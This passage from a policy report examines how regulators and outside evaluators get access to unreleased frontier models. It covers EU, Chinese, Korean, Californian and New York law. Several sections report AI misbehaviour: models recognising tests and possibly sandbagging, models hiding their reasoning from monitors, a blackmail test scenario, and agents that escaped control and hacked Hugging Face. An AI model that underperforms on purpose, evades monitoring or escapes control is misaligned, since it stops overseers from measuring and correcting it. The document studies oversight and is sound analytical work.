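The American export order can explain only part of the delay, though the EU official who spoke to AFP came close to blaming the whole delay on it. About 15 weeks passed between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's announcement, and the order was in force for 18 days of that time. Before the offer, the EU had already gone seven weeks without access while the UK institute was testing the model.

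Washington's influence did last longer than the order. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after the controls ended, according to Business Standard, and a company that had just had its two best models shut down would naturally check with the government before sending one abroad. In the spring, when no export order was in force, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the preview to another 70 organisations. But the UK institute is foreign too, and it was running Mythos 5 by late July, at least six weeks before the Commission could confirm the same for ENISA. American policy may have made the EU's access harder to arrange, but a foreign government body could evidently get access that summer.

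Much of the rest was Anthropic's choice. It decided in April who would get the model, and it had worked with the UK institute for years, whereas ENISA was a new partner. That track record probably counted for a lot. The UK institute also had the expertise and facilities to test these models. The Commission, by contrast, said only that it would take the necessary precautions when journalists asked in May how it would keep such a model secure. OpenAI weighed the same considerations differently when it offered Brussels GPT-5.5 Cyber that month, although that was a different model and the offer was also good publicity.

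Security concerns are harder to separate from that choice because they were Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos. They justify keeping the number of testers small, but they don't explain why the testers should be British rather than German, and they are a weak reason to withhold Mythos 5.1 from an institute that already had Mythos 5. The July incident at the UK institute might have made Anthropic more cautious, but there is no public evidence that it did.

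The Commission had to keep asking because its enforcement powers under EU law began only on 2 August. ENISA got access less than six weeks later. The new powers may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the negotiations had been under way since the spring.

Even if the Commission's powers had applied earlier, they might not have secured access to Mythos Preview in April. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had supplied the model only to partners outside the EU, so the company could have argued that the Act did not apply. The Commission is in a stronger position with the later models. Gizmodo describes Fable 5 as a public version of Mythos with additional guardrails. If the two share a pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model, which has been on the EU market since the summer. The same reasoning would cover Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Commission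 could then use its formal powers to seek an evaluation of the version that ENISA didn't get, though another American export order could still prevent it.

ENISA's access does not replace such an evaluation, because the agency is testing cyber capabilities on terms it negotiated with the developer. Those terms are not public and may limit what ENISA can share with the Commission. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, since nobody doubts that it is a frontier model, but it would matter for a smaller model whose class was uncertain. The EU would then need the developer to agree both to the tests and to the use of the results against the developer's own interest.

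## How much access do outside evaluators need, and how much do they get?

Outside evaluators, whether they work for a government or a non-profit, usually test an unreleased model on terms the developer has agreed to, and those terms affect how far anyone can trust the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued that evaluators who can only send a model prompts and read its answers (black-box access) will miss too much. Most later proposals start from that argument.

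### What a filtered interface can hide

Suppose a model completes a certain hacking task in one attempt out of 20. The public version has a filter that blocks nine out of ten such requests, so a tester sees a success about once in 200 requests. A tester who sends 100 requests has a 61 percent chance of seeing no success. If the developer limits the tester to 20 requests, that chance rises to 90 percent. With the filter off, 100 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success.

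The tester could truthfully report that the model never completed the task. But the developer's staff could use the model's full ability if they ran it without the filter, and so could a thief who copied the weights. Classification ignores safeguards, so it also depends on that full ability.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this kind of mistake a false negative. A false positive is the opposite, overestimating what a model can do, for instance because of a lucky run. Switching off the filters doesn't prevent every false negative, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. Evaluators therefore also need a "helpful-only" version that hasn't had that training.

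### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Errors it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, with filters off; helpful-only and earlier versions; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, tools, safeguards, dual-use topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Mistaking a refusal or a filter for inability |
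| AL2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each word | Settings used when the model runs; detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Chance results from small samples; missing abilities that prompts don't bring out |
| AL3, white-box | The network's internal calculations, which evaluators can read and change | Full internal test reports and transcripts; breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Missing deliberate underperformance; relying on misleading internal results |

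The word probabilities in AL2 save a lot of testing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one. If the correct answer to a dangerous question is a single word with a probability of 2 percent, a tester who can read the probabilities needs one attempt to find it, while a black-box tester needs about 150 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

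An evaluator can train the model further on a few examples of a task. If the model then performs well, that suggests the ability was already largely there. With white-box access, evaluators can also look inside the network for signs that the model is performing below its ability.

Time matters at every level of access. Evaluators with a week have to rely on existing tests, while those with a month can design new ones, fix bugs and repeat tests to check whether a surprising success or failure was due to chance. But developers keep changing a model in the weeks before release, so a long evaluation may describe a version that customers never get.

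Many evaluators have had less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think developers could offer AL2 now, because AL2 access is unlikely to create serious security risks and they expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle most of the remaining risk. Their survey covers only what companies and evaluators have published, so some private arrangements may be more generous.

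Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. An outsider can work out some of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and a helpful-only version would be useful to a criminal. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

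Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers. The auditing organisation AVERI recently audited Google DeepMind through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets an auditor analyse material without receiving a copy of it. Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's site, calls this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools must become more efficient before companies can use them routinely on large models.

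### Does more access give better results?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating three kinds of audit. For each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

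In the first audit, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each. The researchers trained 1,650 small models. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

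In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries it made. On average, seeing the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08, seeing the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. Seeing the middle layer added almost nothing.

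The third audit used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and the probe had to tell which of their replies were lies. Scored in the same way, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less. More data could make up for part of this, but not all:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
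| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They did worst when a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In those cases, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing, and more access tended to lower the scores. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information let the probes specialise in the kinds of lies they were trained on.

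None of these audits measured capability, so they bear only indirectly on classification. The first is the most like an ordinary benchmark, because both average over many outputs. A regulator that wants a benchmark score might therefore gain more from being allowed many queries than from internal access. Internal access becomes more valuable if the regulator suspects that the developer has supplied the wrong model or that the model is answering dishonestly.

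The exact figures will not apply to frontier models. The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs, and a better-designed probe might have done more with the same access. Even so, the study gives regulators good reason to negotiate over queries and computing power as well as access. A developer that refuses to reveal its model's internal layers may be willing to provide more queries.

### What the Code of Practice requires

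A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have independent outsiders evaluate its systemic-risk models, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure.

The Code requires the developer to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods but is much less specific about access. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the Code requires at least AL1, but they infer parts of that minimum from the Code's separate rules on monitoring after release, and a developer could dispute that inference.

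There are two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment and is on the market. For this, it must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences likely to increase the risk. The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

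The first exception saves evaluators from retesting every minor update. But this exception depends on the developer's own benchmark scores, so if those scores understate what a model can do, the developer may conclude that nobody else needs to test it. The second exception could apply fairly often while there are few qualified evaluators.

These rules, like the rest of the safety chapter, don't apply to a developer whose models are all below the compute threshold. Such a developer doesn't have to invite outside evaluators, even if their tests are the only way to find out that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

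### Evaluators inside the company

Conventional evaluators receive a model when the developer decides it is ready for testing. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment does not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. One response is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They can then learn about a model long before the developer offers it for testing.

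Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay. The same month, the company announced that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The arrangement covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was expanding METR's access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

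Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-tier access and is using it to check the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Faculty's arrangement is at an early stage and gives it more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

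Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's access, but bank inspectors work for the regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them. Anthropic invited METR, which doesn't report to the AI Office or any other authority.

The ban on architecture details would also make it harder for a regulator to designate a model based on its number of weights, though an evaluator could still estimate training compute from records of chip use.

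#### The dispute over publication

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be important evidence about risk. A new training method, for example, might explain both why a company is ahead of its competitors and why its next model will be more dangerous than expected from its compute.

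On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic had become more flexible by then, according to a person familiar with the talks. Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

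Access terms can be much more restrictive when an evaluator has less bargaining power or time. Goyal and colleagues note that when METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

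#### Attempts to set common terms

So far, each company and evaluator have negotiated their own terms. The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions for experts to address, including who should count as a qualified evaluator, whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators, how to settle disputes over an evaluation's scope, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report.

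The Commission refers applicants to several existing proposals: a white paper on embedded assessments from the research centre GovAI, a set of principles from Apollo Research, and minimum conditions set out in a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum had already published AEF-1, a general standard for outside evaluations, in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, it recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about the training process and data, existing internal test results and known vulnerabilities.

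The Commission also mentions access beyond these items. It asks whether embedded evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally and logs of how staff use them, and get advance notice of new training methods. A regulator with the same information would learn of unreported internal models and of improvements that don't show up in a compute total. But the workshop is about assessing the risks of models already in the systemic-risk class, and it will not give anyone a right of access.

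### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has already shown how much a well-placed evaluator can learn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and they published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The project was separate from the embedded arrangement and began earlier, though the two overlapped.

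METR's assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Hugging Face investigation took 18 working days. METR held about 15 interviews and saw data on training methods, computing power, benchmark results for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

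METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it.

This is evidence about the compute threshold. If a developer's models can improve twice as fast without its compute also growing twice as fast, a regulator that looks mainly at compute will underestimate the newer models.

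The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A regulator that used such an index to compare a model with the frontier would have a similar problem, because the result could depend on which other models the index included.

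METR also learned about models that no outsider had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment covered three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

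Those estimates came partly from informal polls, and METR found them hard to interpret. If employees really were 12 times as productive, the models should have been improving more than twice as fast, unless something other than staff time was slowing the work. But the polls show that employees considered the newest model much more useful than the one that selected partners had received in June.

#### What Anthropic removed

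Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though it did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

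Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give competitors a "roadmap" and worsen the risks METR worries about.

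This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against giving it confidentially to a regulator that doesn't build models. The AI Office has the power to request information from providers, so it could ask Anthropic for the unredacted material. It couldn't use that power on METR, which isn't a provider, and Anthropic could reply that the Act doesn't cover models it has never released.

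Deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to study the risks of AI agents inside the companies. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The study was about how models might misbehave, and that probably reveals less to a competitor than an account of why models are improving.

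#### The public report and the private one

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written for a smaller audience. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

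The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

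A regulator that applies a threshold should expect the same difficulty. A developer whose model is just below the threshold can choose wording that is accurate but suggests the model is well below it. To notice this, the regulator needs the underlying figures and someone who can interpret them.

Even then, it may not get a clear answer. METR staff disagreed among themselves about how fast Anthropic was progressing. Their view of what might slow the company down changed several times as they received more detailed information, so they were not confident in their final view. More access ruled out some explanations, but several others still fitted the evidence.

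### When a model suspects a test

Even evaluators with full access can get misleading results if the model behaves differently during tests. In its December 2026 report on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Evaluators have faced the problem of models recognising tests before, but it seems to have become harder to avoid. In mid-2025 the AI company Scale gave Claude Opus 4 a set of fictional office emails to see whether it would blackmail someone. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* reports that the model immediately identified the scenario as a test. The researchers changed the names, added routine emails and made the incriminating ones subtler until the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned a test. They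 could not tell from this whether the model had stopped suspecting a test or had only stopped writing about it.

When the model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, evaluators have very few other runs to compare with those, about eight in 200. If the model misbehaved in one out of ten situations it took to be real, evaluators would still have a 43 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those eight.

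This affects alignment tests most, because they measure what a model chooses to do, whereas classification depends on what a model can do. The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 performed below its ability in any test, since a model could suspect that its programming skills are being tested and still do its best. But a model that can recognise tests could also hold back in them, which researchers call sandbagging, and then use its full ability in real work.

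Low scores are less reliable than high ones because a model may be sandbagging. A model can't solve problems beyond its ability, so a frontier-level score is good evidence of frontier-level capability, unless the model saw the answers in training or exploited a loophole in the test. A low score could mean that the model is weak or that it is deliberately underperforming.

Under the AI Act, the developer bears the burden of proof for a model above the compute threshold, so the Commission could reasonably give little weight to low benchmark scores. Below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can't designate a model simply because it might have hidden capabilities.

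Deeper access can reduce the doubt. If a model's score jumps after brief further training on a few examples, the original score probably understated its ability. Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it is failing on purpose, but the UK institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. Looking inside the network isn't a dependable alternative yet. Of the lies Goyal and colleagues studied, switching to a different answer under pressure most resembles sandbagging, and it is the kind their probes failed to detect on Llama and Mistral.

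Records of a model's real work are harder to distort in this way, because the model isn't being tested. If a developer's engineers prefer a new internal model to the company's best released one, a regulator has good reason to doubt a test that ranks the new model lower. Before release, only the developer has those records, so an evaluator who receives just the model won't see them.

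## Which other laws let a state see or stop a model before release?

Outside evaluators can examine an unreleased model only on terms its developer accepts. China, South Korea, California and New York have passed laws that impose some duties to the state regardless of the developer's consent. The main questions about each law are what triggers these duties, what a developer must hand over before release, whether officials may inspect or test the model, and whether they may delay or forbid its release. Only China routinely makes companies wait for approval, and its officials mostly check the content of a model's answers rather than its capabilities.

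### China: approval before a public launch

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capability" (roughly, if people could use it to spread views or to organise), the company must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that this full procedure covers models a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app, and neither procedure depends on training compute.

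Companies apply through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They submit a report on their own security assessment, the rules their staff followed when labelling training data, the user agreement, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials then question the model themselves. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that the CAC was testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups, and that many of the questions concerned politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

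A technical document from February 2024, since turned into a national standard, sets out what the company's own assessment must measure. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of other people's rights. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The document also advises companies to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it sets no tests for them.

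A small chatbot with a good filter could pass these tests, and so could a frontier model able to break into computer networks, as long as it handled the political questions acceptably. The tests also reward refusals, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities must switch off to learn much. The CAC could therefore examine a model for months without learning whether it would belong in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

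Companies had completed filings for 796 services by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. AppInChina puts the total at 988 by 30 June, so the CAC was accepting about 48 a month. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so its approval rate is unknown. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service.

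The requirement can delay a launch. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the authorities had approved it. Part of the delay was because the rules did not take effect until mid-August.

The Measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could use a frontier model in-house for a year, or sell it only abroad, without filing anything under them. Officials can ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, but only for services the Measures cover. The answers would help them estimate training compute. Since January 2026, a broader clause in the Cybersecurity Law has committed the government to strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight for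 AI, which may lead to further rules, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

China's experience shows that a regulator can cope with the volume of pre-release filings. The CAC handles hundreds a year, and companies comply because they can't reach Chinese consumers otherwise. But the CAC mainly tests for prohibited content, so its record is no evidence that officials can identify dangerous capabilities before release. Testing for those takes longer and needs rarer skills, so a regulator that managed 48 content reviews a month might manage only a few capability evaluations.

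### South Korea: powers on hold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach because it uses compute to define a class of "high-performance AI". The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. To qualify, a model must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's safety or basic rights. Korean officials said at the start that no model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria. Outside estimates already put xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26, so the additional conditions presumably excluded it.

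Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 of the Act contains the safety duties for this class. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle, set up a system for handling incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. None of these duties has a deadline tied to release. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company can determine its system's class itself or through a government agency, and the duties apply when it offers the system. The Act therefore doesn't seem to cover a model that stays inside the company.

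If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials into a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the breach. The AI Office, by contrast, cannot enter premises when it investigates a model. Cooley (2026) lists refusing an inspection and violating a corrective order among the grounds for a fine, but the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

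The ministry is barely using these powers for now. The US International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will defer investigations and fines except in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim says the pause also covers corrective orders. According to ministry documents quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the aim is an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". There is no public record of the ministry investigating an unreleased model.

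### California: early coverage, little to inspect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as South Korea's, but without South Korea's further conditions. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has "initiated the training" of one. The law thus applies from the first day of the training run, whether or not the developer ever sells the model, and is much clearer on this point than the AI Act.

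California's law doesn't require a developer to tell the state that it has started a run above the threshold, or to report its compute. The model belongs to the class automatically, and the state may first learn of it when the public does, from the transparency report that the developer must publish by the time it deploys the model. That report covers the model's capabilities and limitations and, for large developers, the results of safety assessments.

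"Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have two further duties that begin earlier. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If a company used a new model in-house for six months before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the state could expect about two summaries before release.

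SB 53 is the first of these laws to give a government regular information about models that only staff can use, and New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty when it takes effect in 2027. The information may be limited because the company only has to summarize whatever assessments it has made, and it chooses the methods. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal-use assessments public, but lawmakers dropped this and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. Outside experts therefore can't compare a summary with what they know about the company's other models.

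#### Who checks

SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model or block its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a group report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way to produce evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work, and credits the state with some power to verify companies' claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The critics have the stronger argument on verification, because a state that cannot examine the model can mostly check a company's statements only against the company's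 other statements.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The group replied that if the wording was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the law only requires a developer to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

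The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The company in the earlier example, with an annual turnover of €20 billion, would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

#### What California did after the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls can count without injury, but state officials evidently didn't think this case qualified. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the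 first rogue AI hacks*) that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta used powers that are not specific to AI. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He has since sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. One of the two models involved had never been released (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), so California has used compulsory powers over an unreleased model.

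The subpoenas have had mixed results so far. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

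If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests experimental models, or perhaps to stop some tests until it does. That would be a stronger restriction than anything in SB 53, but it would come long after the danger, and only because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI. The state can't bring a nuisance suit without a nuisance, so it can't use one to examine a capable model that hasn't left the environment its developer put it in.

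### New York: a regulator that can ask for more

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, but the Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so New York has no powers under it in late 2026.

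The amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped this ban, so the state can't stop a model's release.

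The RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in who supervises. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will run the system, funded by fees on large developers. These developers must also file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The statements should at least give New York an official list of the companies that build frontier models, though not of the models.

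The department can also write further rules. Under the Act, it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could in principle require advance notice of large training runs without new legislation. A developer would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the frameworks and reports the Act describes. According to Davis Polk, the office may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, and the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

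Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit, though the New York bill did until lawmakers removed the requirement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, but no federal statute has yet done so. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband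 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and the objection of EPIC, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the commission has authority to override state law.

EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, but pressure can still lead a state to change its law. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. California and New York have kept their AI laws.

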